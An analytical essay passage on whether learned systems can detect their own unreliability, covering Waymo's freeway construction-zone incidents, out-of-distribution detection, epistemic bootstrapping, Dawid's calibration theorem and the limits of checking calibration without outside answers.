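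*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no collision occurred. The closure was on a freeway, which the declared domain includes, but the domain's description does not mention construction zones.

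Waymo knew about the problem because similar incidents in May had led it to pause freeway rides and make changes, before gradually resuming the rides from late July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the national road-safety regulator, gives two possible causes for cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones: failing to recognise the zone, and wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. These need different repairs, since adding construction zones to a list of exclusions won't stop a car that doesn't recognise one. If the car recognises the zone but ranks another hazard higher, its designers have included the condition but given it too little weight.

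Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. However, the company wrote in its January letter that the published comparison is for surface streets, and it began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. The record may therefore be accurate but contain little evidence about freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles belong to versions that may differ from the current one.

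On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company could show that they safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In effect, the state redrew the cars' operating domain so that a map can be used to check whether a car is inside it. This is a crude solution because it prevents many safe trips to avoid a few dangerous ones. But a condition is useful only if something can reliably check whether it holds, and the cars had shown that they could not reliably detect closed lanes.

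### Noise and ignorance

Instead of relying on a list, a system can learn to recognize cases it has too little experience of. To do this, it needs to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world, such as the randomness of a fair coin, which we can toss a million times and still be no better at predicting the next toss. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from ignorance. If we have never tossed a particular bent coin, we may also give heads a 50% chance, but we could improve that estimate a lot with a hundred tosses. A single confidence score combines both kinds, but only epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the system lacks experience of a case.

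A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several copies of a network from different random seeds and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) popularised such ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*. The calculation uses entropy, written *H*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For *K* copies with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and average *p̄*,

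$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Suppose two copies of a model each give a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. The entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and so is the average of their individual entropies. The difference between these measures disagreement, and here it is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. If one copy gives 99% and the other 1%, the average prediction is still 50% and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each copy's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits count as ignorance.

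The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different seeds disagreed on the labels of 16% of the test images, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose one classifier. An ensemble uses this disagreement to estimate uncertainty. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted data. Ensembles generally did best, but every method's estimates got worse as the distortion increased. Copies that share their training data and design can also share a mistake, so a hundred copies of the Thule system could all have been wrong about the missiles.

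Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training cases. They usually compare the numbers a network computes in its inner layers, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, find the average μ of these numbers for each class, together with a matrix Σ that records how they vary and move together. An input with numbers *f* then has the distance

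$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

A system that computes one number for each image can measure how unusual an image is by how many standard deviations its number is from the training average. For example, if the number averages 10 for training images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 2, an image that produces 18 is 4 standard deviations away. The developer picks a cut-off, perhaps one that 95% of familiar images pass, and the system flags any image beyond it.

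### Three results about the limits of detectors

A model that has learned how probable every possible input is can still fail to identify unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports this failure in a generative model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave photographs of house numbers a far higher probability than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers needed an average of 2.39 bits for each of their 3,072 pixel values, and the animals and vehicles needed 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Over a whole image, that difference makes the house numbers more probable by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

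A model can assign a high probability to an input that looks nothing like its training data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though ordinary sequences contain about 600 heads. Similarly, photographs of house numbers can be highly probable under a model trained on photographs of animals because they are smoother. Later methods check whether an input's probability is typical instead of whether it is high, which fixes some of these failures.

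Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any general method could detect foreign inputs, meaning those from outside the training distribution. The learner trains only on familiar cases. Given enough of them, it must come close to the best detector available to it, whatever the foreign inputs turn out to be. Fang and colleagues proved this impossible in several broad settings. For example, suppose a hospital's usual scanner and a foreign scanner both produce some blurred scans. Whether a detector should flag a blurred scan depends on which scanner produces more of them, but the training data contain nothing from the foreign scanner. Both answers fit the training data, so any method will be wrong in one of the two situations. The researchers also gave narrower conditions under which detection is learnable. Their theorems therefore rule out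 a universal detector, but detection may still be possible when developers can safely assume something about the foreign inputs.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a more direct approach in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Some networks output a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single one, with a wide spread standing for ignorance. Developers hoped to train this spread in the usual way, by penalising bad predictions. A coin shows what goes wrong. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, suppose a model spreads its belief over possible chances of heads *p*, with weights *Q*(*p*), and training minimises the average penalty

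$$\int Q(p)\,\bigl[-7\ln p-3\ln(1-p)\bigr]\,dp$$

The penalty in the square brackets is smallest at *p* = 0.7, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. The model therefore does best by putting all its weight on exactly 70%, even though ten tosses leave the true chance uncertain. Developers could instead average the possible chances first and then apply the penalty. But then a model that puts all its weight on 70% gets the same penalty as one with a wide spread around 70%, so training doesn't push the model toward the right width. Bengs and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of penalties in 2023. Ensembles avoid the problem because nobody trains their spread directly, but for the same reason nothing ensures that the copies' predictions differ by the right amount.

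*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) overcomes this obstacle by using several independent answers for each input. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of pneumonia for every scan in some group, and two doctors diagnose each scan independently. If the scans are truly ambiguous, the doctors will agree about half the time. If half the scans clearly show pneumonia and the rest clearly do not, the doctors will always agree, and the 50% reflects the model's inability to tell the scans apart. Pairs of answers can therefore separate noise in the data from the model's ignorance, which single answers cannot do. The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the pairs, not foreign inputs.

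Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) question whether dividing uncertainty into aleatoric (noise) and epistemic (missing knowledge) suits language-model agents. Uncertainty from an ambiguous request looks like noise until the agent asks what the user meant, and then disappears. For an agent that can ask questions, knowing what information is missing may be more useful than separate totals for the two kinds of uncertainty.

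### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detecting unfamiliar inputs, even perfectly, is different from detecting errors. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and it may confidently label a photograph of an aeroplane that happens to contain one of those features. Detectors that use the classifier's uncertainty therefore flag ambiguous images of cats and can miss aeroplanes. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and ensembles did not remove this mismatch.

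A system can also be right about an unfamiliar input if it has learned a relation that holds well beyond its training cases, just as someone who has learned to add can add two numbers nobody has added before. This is much of the reason for using a learned system. Suppose a system is wrong on 45 of 900 familiar inputs and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. If it abstains on every unfamiliar input, it avoids 20 errors but loses 80 correct answers, and it still makes the 45 errors on familiar inputs, about 70% of the original total.

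Some of the remaining errors occur when a familiar-looking input has come to mean something else. At Thule, the radar echoes looked like those missiles might have produced. After a laboratory changes its test kit, a reading the model has seen thousands of times may mean something different about the patient. Measuring an input's distance from the training cases cannot reveal either problem, because the input is close to them.

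### Testing whether the representation is adequate

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, June 2026, substantially revised in September) examines whether a system can detect that its own representation has become inadequate. The representation is the set of features, variables or rules the system uses to organise what it observes. The proposal starts from patterns of error instead of unusual inputs.

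In one of the paper's examples, a classifier is right 95% of the time but keeps failing on the same small subgroup, even after retraining. The representation may lack a distinction that matters for this group, but the group's labels may also be unreliable, its cases may differ from those in training, or the data may omit a relevant fact about the context. In another example, errors rise after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibration shows that the new sensor's readings are shifted by a systematic amount, and correcting for this restores the original pattern of errors, so the representation did not need to change.

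Their procedure has seven stages:

1. Record what the system and its instruments actually produced.
2. State which claims each observation supports.
3. Test whether the current representation accounts for the observations.
4. If it may not, list the rival explanations.
5. Decide whether an apparent change over time is ordinary variation, gradual drift, adaptation or something deeper.
6. Check the measurements and the analysis itself for faults.
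7. Choose a "probe", an observation for which the rival explanations predict different results.

If no available observation can distinguish between the possible explanations for a system's errors, the verdict should be "non-determined". When the system fails on a particular subgroup, one could test both newly verified labels and a richer representation. If the errors persist with the better labels and disappear only with the richer representation, the original representation was probably at fault.

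The captain at Thule used a probe in this sense. Real echoes would stop once the transmitter was switched off, but false targets generated by the radar itself would stay on the screen. Waymo could probe its car by replaying the approach to a closure with the other hazards removed. If the car still drove in, it probably failed to recognise the closure, but if it stopped, it more likely prioritised the hazards wrongly the first time.

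Raynal and colleagues report no experiments. They describe a benchmark with six kinds of case, including some in which the representation is adequate and the system should find no fault. They say it would count against the framework if, for example, it raised more false alarms than ordinary diagnostic tools, or if its probes were no better than a general request for more data. They admit that the framework may be a new name for model criticism, the established statistical practice of looking for patterns in a model's errors. That is a real possibility, since each stage has precedents and nobody has yet produced the results needed to justify combining them.

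Checking the instruments before blaming the representation is sensible whatever the benchmark shows. The framework has two larger gaps as a way for an autonomous system to decide whether to trust its next output. First, it can choose between explanations only after someone or something has thought of them, and at Thule the difficult step was thinking of the moon. Second, it needs a pattern to examine. Some patterns, such as a lasting disagreement between two sensors, can appear without outside answers, but a run of errors in one subgroup becomes visible only once somebody finds out the answers were wrong. Engineers could use the procedure after several cars had driven into closures, but a car approaching the first closure would have no such pattern to examine.

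## Whether a forecaster can have grounds for trusting itself

A system that never finds out which of its outputs were wrong could still try to build a track record from the outputs themselves. Philosophers discuss this idea using a story that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 and Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. A driver called Roxanne learns how much fuel is in her car only by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think that it is or isn't.

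On the first day the gauge reads full, so Roxanne believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten. Her reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping, has four steps:

1. The gauge reads full, as she can see.
2. The tank is full, which she believes because of the gauge.
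3. The gauge is therefore right today.
4. The same is true of all ten days, so the gauge is reliable.

This reasoning is flawed, because a gauge stuck on "full" would also have scored ten out of ten, as would a language model that marked its own exam using its own answers as the key. But it is hard to say which step is wrong. The first is an observation, the third follows from the first two, and the fourth is ordinary induction. Under reliabilism, the second step is justified because the gauge is reliable, and therefore so is the process that produced her belief. Vogel therefore used the story as a counterexample to reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argues that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable.

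Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, had already examined the same pattern in arguments that our senses are reliable. Someone might list many things they believed because they saw them, note that each was true, and conclude that sight is reliable. But they know that each was true only by looking. The argument is circular because the grounds for its premises come from sight, whereas in an ordinary circular argument the conclusion is itself a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without relying on that same source at some point. Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion.

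Roxanne is in a better position than someone who doubts all their senses, because she could measure the fuel with a dipstick. Learned systems are mostly in her position. People can check a diagnosis or a weather forecast independently, so a system's developers have less excuse for relying on a circular argument.

### Where to block the inference

A strict response is to deny that Roxanne knows the tank is full. Cohen formulated the principle behind this response, that a source can give someone knowledge only if they already know it is reliable. The principle stops bootstrapping at once, but *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* notes that it leads to a version of the old problem of the criterion. Roxanne cannot use the dipstick until she knows it is reliable, and she cannot learn that from another instrument until she knows that one is reliable too. If the principle applies to every source, she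 can never learn that any of them is reliable.

On a more lenient view, Roxanne knows how much fuel she has but cannot use this knowledge to score the gauge. People do rely on gauges they have never checked. Someone who takes this view has to explain why a belief can be good enough for planning a journey but not for assessing the gauge. A plausible answer is that a test has to be able to fail, and Roxanne would have marked the gauge correct whatever it read. The philosopher David James Barnett thinks the fault is more general, because it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. On his view, a hospital that has serious doubts about a classifier should not rely on the classifier's diagnoses either.

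In terms of probability, Roxanne's mistake is to use each reading twice, once as the gauge's reading and once as the true fuel level. Suppose the gauge has four marks, all four fuel levels are equally likely each day, and she begins with even odds that the gauge works perfectly or that its needle points at random. Any reading then has a probability of 1/4 in both cases, so ten readings leave the odds even. But if she counts those readings as ten observed matches between gauge and tank, the odds that the gauge works rise to 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one, because each match has a probability of 1 if the gauge works and 1/4 if it doesn't.

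Someone whose probabilities follow the rules will not make this mistake, but the same rules lead to another kind of self-trust that is harder to avoid.

### Dawid's theorem

Statisticians call a forecaster coherent if their forecasts obey the laws of probability. No set of bets that a coherent forecaster considers fair can guarantee them a loss. A Bayesian forecaster is coherent and updates on each new piece of evidence. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid imagined such a forecaster giving a probability of rain each day and learning whether it rained before making the next forecast.

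Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run on any set of days selected by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the day before. For example, the rule could select all days with a forecast close to 30%. Being calibrated on those days means that, if the rule keeps selecting new days forever, the share of them on which it rains gets ever closer to their average forecast.

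To see why, let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if it rains on day *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *F*ᵢ be the forecast. For a coherent forecaster, *F*ᵢ is simply the expected value of *Y*ᵢ given everything known the day before. The expected error *Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ is therefore zero, whatever has happened so far, and past errors are no help in predicting the next one. The errors behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The variance of each is *F*ᵢ(1 − *F*ᵢ), which is never more than 1/4, so over *k* days

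$$\mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i-F_i)\right)^{2}\right]\le\frac{1}{4k}$$

After 10,000 days, the average error should typically be no more than half a percentage point. Dawid's full proof uses a theorem about martingales, or fair games, to show that the error is certain to vanish in the long run, rather than just probably small. The proof relies only on the forecaster's own expectations and uses no facts about the weather.

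Dawid illustrates the consequence with temperatures. Each day the forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum, a figure it believes the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's outcome is like a fair coin toss, independent of all previous days. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 800 of 1,000 days. The expected number is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the result is 19 standard deviations too high. The forecaster gave such a run a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁸⁵.

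Suppose the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 800 of 1,000 days. A coherent forecaster cannot conclude from this record that its medians are too low, although almost anyone else would. Its next median already reflects whatever it has learned from those days, so it still gives the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding that median and has to attribute the record to chance. If it raised that probability to 80% because of the record, it would be giving one event two different probabilities on the same information.

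The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, gives an example of how weak a requirement coherence is. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. By Dawid's theorem, this person is also certain of being calibrated, though most of us would expect one of their forecasts to be wrong within days.

A forecaster's certainty that it is calibrated is therefore no evidence that it is. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and every coherent forecaster is certain of its own calibration, including one that expects rain on odd-numbered days. Like Roxanne's ten out of ten, the certainty would be there whether or not the forecaster was calibrated.

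Kadane did not find the theorem disturbing. It assumes that a forecaster has settled in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do, and never forgets anything. Kadane thought it reasonable for such a forecaster to expect to learn everything in the infinite long run, and pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a claim about a limit. *The calibration question* suggests that forecasters may well attribute some bad results to luck, but have to weigh luck against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate. Dawid thought that after a long enough run, people should suspect their own probabilities and revise or replace them, even though this is incoherent. With 800 out of 1,000, Dawid's advice seems clearly right, because a forecaster who waits for the infinite long run will never have to correct anything.

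### An adversary who controls the snow

Dawid doubted that any forecaster could avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method can set the true chance of rain each day to something other than the forecast. In Oakes's version, a forecast of 30% leads to a true chance of 80%, and a forecast of 70% leads to one of 30%. In the long run it will rain on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, so the forecaster is not calibrated.

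A simpler adversary makes it snow exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below one half. It snows after a forecast of 30% but not after one of 70%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster fails only because the weather depends on their forecasts. Someone else who knew the forecaster's method could predict the weather perfectly by calculating each forecast and reversing it.

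Unlike snow, people often react to predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam and crowd onto it otherwise. Together, the drivers then act as the simple adversary, although none of them wants the app to fail.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), uses the adversary to argue that calibration normally fails. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. One player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the finished, infinite record, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent this. On each turn the spoiler writes down the weather the adversary would have chosen until the forecaster's average error is at least 0.25 on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. If there have been 100 low forecasts so far, 300 more low forecasts are always enough,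 even if all the earlier errors were in the opposite direction. The spoiler can do this on every turn, so the two averages never both settle at zero. Because the spoiler has a winning strategy, the records on which the forecaster is calibrated form a negligible set in the topological sense. Belot concludes that if rationality requires coherence, it requires people to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

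Belot's mathematics is right, but "typical" in the topological sense does not mean likely. A forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be calibrated with probability 1, but the sequences in which half the tosses are heads are also topologically negligible. Belot's result is therefore no reason to expect weather forecasts to be miscalibrated. It does show that a forecaster cannot justify their certainty by saying they would be calibrated on nearly every possible record, because whether that is true depends on how one measures "nearly every". If they measure it with their own probabilities, their argument is circular in the same way as Dawid's.

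### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) found that a forecaster can defeat the adversary by randomizing its forecasts. Suppose the forecaster announces 49% or 51% at random, and the adversary must choose the weather before learning which. The adversary can no longer make it snow only on the 49% days. If it snows half the time, it will snow on about half the days with each forecast, so both forecasts will be off by only about one percentage point. If it snows more often than that, the forecaster will see this in the record and move to higher numbers. An adversary who sees the forecast first still wins, and *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) stresses that neither side may know the other's choice before making its own.

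Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove that a suitable method exists by treating the contest as a game. Suppose the adversary had to reveal its plan in advance, including the odds of any coin tosses but not their results. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of snow each day and announce it to the nearest percentage point. Over a long enough run, it would be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a player who can do this well against every known plan can do equally well without knowing the plan, by choosing at random in the right way. The forecaster can therefore be nearly calibrated on every possible sequence. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, showed that the error of the best such methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* days, and that in general no such method can do better.

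Unlike Dawid's forecaster, this one has a good reason to expect to be calibrated, since the proof doesn't depend on the forecaster's beliefs about the weather. But it can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with weather that alternates between dry and rainy days. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is someone who says 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one. A third person who says 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy ones is miscalibrated but much more useful than the first. Systems A and B differed in the same way, and the randomised forecaster is guaranteed only the calibration that A had.

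Stricter tests help less than one might hope. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rainy, rainy, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but it always rains on days that follow two dry ones, which a stricter test would detect. Foster and Vohra report that a randomised forecaster can pass every such test that a computer program could carry out. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with equally high probability.

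An examiner can get around Sandroni's theorem in two ways. One is to exploit the fact that an ignorant forecaster may need an impractical amount of computing power to pass. Foster and Vohra cite a quick test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. The other is to compare two forecasters, since some tests reliably identify the one who knows the true probabilities if the other does not. But these methods are for an outside examiner. The randomised forecaster itself knows that the event will turn out to have happened on about 30% of the days for which it forecast 30%, but that is no reason to think that 30% is a well-informed estimate for tomorrow. The forecaster must also learn each day's outcome to achieve this match, so the method is no use to a system that never gets outside answers.

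### Roush's rule for second-guessing

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), explains how someone can use evidence about their own reliability to correct a particular belief. In her example, you saw a murder and are 95% confident that John did it. You then learn that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. You have learned nothing new about John, but it seems you should become less sure.

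Let *q* be the claim that John did it and *n* your current confidence. Let *z* be your estimate of your reliability, meaning the objective chance that *q* is true when you believe it with confidence *n*. Roush's rule is

$$P_{\text{new}}(q)=P_{\text{old}}\bigl(q\mid \text{my confidence is } n \text{ and my reliability at } n \text{ is } z\bigr)=z$$

Under this rule, your confidence should match how reliable you believe you are. Suppose you are 95% confident, but you believe that witnesses with that much confidence in conditions like yours are right 70% of the time. Your confidence should then drop to 70%. Under the earlier policy of acting only above 80%, you would now have to hand the case to someone else. The rule can also raise your confidence if you learn that you tend to be too cautious.

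Roush derives the rule from the widely accepted principle that your confidence in a claim should equal what you think its objective chance is. We already apply it to other people's beliefs. If Alice is 90% sure of something, and you think she is right only half the time when she is that sure of such claims, you should be 50% sure, provided you know nothing else about the matter. Roush proposes treating your own beliefs the same way.

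This seems to lead to a regress, because after dropping to 70% you could ask how reliable you are at 70%. Roush answers that each new question needs its own evidence. The relevant cases are those in which you began at 95% and corrected to 70%, rather than all cases in which you were 70% sure. There are usually few such cases, and you should stop correcting when the evidence runs out. If the 70% came from a table that applies to every 95% belief, the relevant cases are the ones already in the table, and the answer is 70% again.

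Dawid called this kind of recalibration incoherent, and Roush avoids the problem only by dropping the assumption that a rational person knows their own beliefs perfectly. If you were certain that your confidence in a claim was 95%, and also certain that claims you hold with that confidence are true 70% of the time, the rule would require your confidence to be both 95% and 70%. Roush replies that how confident you are is an ordinary fact about the world, which you can be wrong about, and that rationality doesn't require you to know it any more than it requires you to know how many people have swine flu.

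The rule's usefulness also depends on how accurate *z* is. Roush says that the rule should help people whose beliefs about their own reliability are sound, but they need some basis for those beliefs. If Roxanne took *z* from her ten days of readings, it would be 100%, and under the rule she should trust the gauge completely.

### Whether learned systems escape the theorem

Dawid thought the theorem was harmless for a "constructed statistical system", such as a program that diagnoses patients, because people adjust or discard such a program when its predictions conflict with the facts. Current learned systems seem to lack the coherence the theorem requires. A language model can give a statement a 70% chance and, in a separate conversation, give its negation a 50% chance. Most models in use also have fixed weights, so they don't learn from each outcome as Dawid's forecaster does.

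But a language model's next-word probabilities do satisfy the theorem. The model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and drawing one at random according to those probabilities, which multiply together into a single coherent distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" 60% and "Canberra", the correct answer, 40%. If it answers 1,000 times, it will write "Sydney" about 600 times, which matches its 60% even though most of its answers are wrong. Anyone can reproduce Dawid's result this way, because a model scored against text it wrote itself is calibrated on every word, no matter what it has learned.

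No theorem forces a model with incoherent stated probabilities to be certain of its own calibration, but such a model can still have no information about its errors. To correct its confidence, a system needs a process that compares its outputs with what happened. Temperature scaling does this with a set of held-out answers. A program could do it continually by recording an agent's stated chances of success and the results, then adjusting later estimates. Both are recalibration in Dawid's sense, and neither requires a person to step in each time.

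A system need not compare predictions with outcomes itself. If an agent reads that models like it are right on only 70% of the medical questions to which they give 95% confidence, it can apply Roush's rule straight away, but only because someone else has checked those models' answers. AlphaFold's training on its own most confident predictions also used outside information, although it resembles bootstrapping. Its developers had trained the confidence score on measured structures, and they could test the new model on measured structures too. A system can find some of its errors without checking outcomes, for example by noticing that two of its answers contradict each other, but consistent answers may still all be wrong.

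Comparing past predictions with their outcomes doesn't show whether the next case will be like the past ones. Foster and Vohra's method doesn't assume that it will be, but it guarantees calibration only over a long run. Anyone who uses past cases to correct a single prediction is assuming that those cases are a good guide to this one.

### A machine that derives its own convergence

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, object to assumptions of this kind. They argue that a machine has learned a true probability only if it meets two conditions. The Truth Condition requires its estimates to converge to the true value. The Assurance Condition requires the machine to prove that they will, using only mathematics, definitions and its record of observations. Kim and Kang call a machine that converges without such a proof a "lucky guesser".

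The proof must not assume that the data come independently from a single source, as learning theory usually does. No finite record can establish this assumption, and Kim and Kang argue that a machine that relies on it to learn a true probability is reasoning in a circle, because the assumption is already a claim about that probability. They also reject a compromise in which the machine is only 90% sure of converging, because a proof either exists or it doesn't.

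The Assurance Condition is a severe version of Cohen's principle that a source gives knowledge only to those who already know that it is reliable, and it has a similar drawback. In Kim and Kang's only example of successful learning, a machine learns the probability of a sentence in an "ideal corpus" of everything people have said or written up to a given time. If a sentence appears 20 times in a corpus of a billion sentences, its probability is 20 in a billion. A machine with the whole corpus can prove this by counting, but it has nothing left to predict. Kim and Kang acknowledge that their result does not cover new sentences, which have a count of zero, and list them as an open problem. Language models write new sentences all the time, and a doctor's next patient is likewise missing from the records of past patients.

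Kim and Kang's proof that a successful learner meets the Assurance Condition has a further weakness. It closely follows Dawid's martingale argument and establishes certainty only by the machine's own probabilities. A coherent forecaster has that kind of certainty even if its forecasts are bad. The proof also selects the times when the machine's estimate equals the true probability, which the machine cannot identify from its record, whereas Dawid's theorem requires the forecaster to be able to tell in advance which days count. This part of the proof assumes that the estimates are correct, so it doesn't show how a machine could derive their correctness from what it has observed. This would still be a problem if Kim and Kang replied that assurance means a derivation from the record, not just a probability of 1.

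Kim and Kang are right that finite data cannot prove an assumption about all future data, but a forecaster can lack such a proof without being merely lucky. By their definition, a machine approximates a probability only if it can prove that it is close. A weather service with decades of accurate forecasts but no such proof would therefore not count as approximating the chance of rain. A reliabilist would say that the service can know the chance of rain without one, and its users have its record as evidence.

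Kim and Kang also contrast forecasting with mathematics, where a language model can propose a proof and a separate program can check it conclusively, however unreliable the model is. They point out that no such checker exists for a probability. Rain tomorrow would be compatible with a true chance of 30%, 50% or 90%. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast was right, though a long series can still discredit a forecaster, as 800 high temperatures out of 1,000 would.

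## What can be checked without outside answers

A long run of bad forecasts can discredit a forecaster only if someone records what happened. Many systems in use have no such record. They have only their inputs, outputs and weights, and whatever they can compute from these within their owners' budgets. Whether a system can determine its own reliability from these alone can be treated as a mathematical question, and part of the answer has a very short proof.

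### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and its classifier gives 90% confidence to each of its next 1,000 diagnoses. Nobody has confirmed any of them. If 900 are right, the classifier is calibrated. If only 500 are right, because disease looks different on the new scanner, the expected calibration error is 0.4. The scans, diagnoses, confidence scores and weights are the same in both cases, and only the facts about the patients differ.

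Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, turned this observation into a theorem about every method of estimating calibration error without outside answers. The proof takes two lines:

1. A calibrated world with error 0 and a miscalibrated world with error *g* produce the same data, so the method returns the same estimate *v* in both.
2. Since |*v* − 0| + |*v* − *g*| ≥ *g*, the estimate is wrong by at least *g*/2 in one of the two worlds.

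For the hospital, any estimate is off by at least 0.2 in at least one of the two worlds. The worst case is a system that gives every answer 100% confidence and is either always right or always wrong. Then *g* is 1, and the safest estimate, 0.5, is off by 0.5 in both cases. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the proof holds for any method that is a function of the data. Dawid's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

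Wang applies the result to asking a model to check its own reasoning, sampling several answers to see whether they agree, and having another language model grade the answers. This goes a little too far, because the proof assumes the data never rule out either world, and sometimes they do. Suppose a system answers every yes-or-no question one way and a rewording of it the other way, with 90% confidence each time. Exactly half its answers are wrong, so its calibration error is 0.4, and anyone can work this out without outside answers. A grading model may also have learned facts the first model lacks, though its grades alone don't show how good those facts are. But the theorem does rule out inferring correctness from agreement, which is the inference people most want to make.

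Wang's experiments with language models add little to the proof. The abstract reports no significant correlation between confidence and the size of the calibration gap in 80% of cases, but the text gives 89%. Each correlation is calculated from only a handful of confidence bins, so a nonzero correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

### How many outside answers it takes

If someone can obtain outside answers, the question becomes how many they need. Suppose a system has an error rate of ε and its confidence is off by δ. In *m* cases with outside answers, the miscalibration changes the expected number of errors by *m*δ, while chance alone typically moves the number by about √(*m*ε). The change begins to stand out from chance when these are equal, which gives

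$$m\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta^{2}}$$

For a system that is rarely wrong, it is natural to look for a miscalibration as large as the error rate itself, where the system makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies. Then δ = ε and *m* is about 1/ε cases. Wang proves that no method can reliably detect such a miscalibration with far fewer cases.

A system that gives every answer 99.9% confidence will average one error in 1,000 answers if it is calibrated, and two if its true error rate is 0.1 percentage points higher. Someone who checks 100 answers will find no errors 90% of the time if the system is calibrated and 82% of the time if it isn't, so finding none is almost no evidence of calibration. With 1,000 answers, the chances of finding no errors are 37% and 14%, which is still weak evidence. With 10,000, the expected numbers of errors are 10 and 20, and a tester who uses 15 as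 the cutoff will classify the system correctly about nine times in ten. The rule of three reflects the same fact, that rare errors become informative only when a sample is large enough to contain some.

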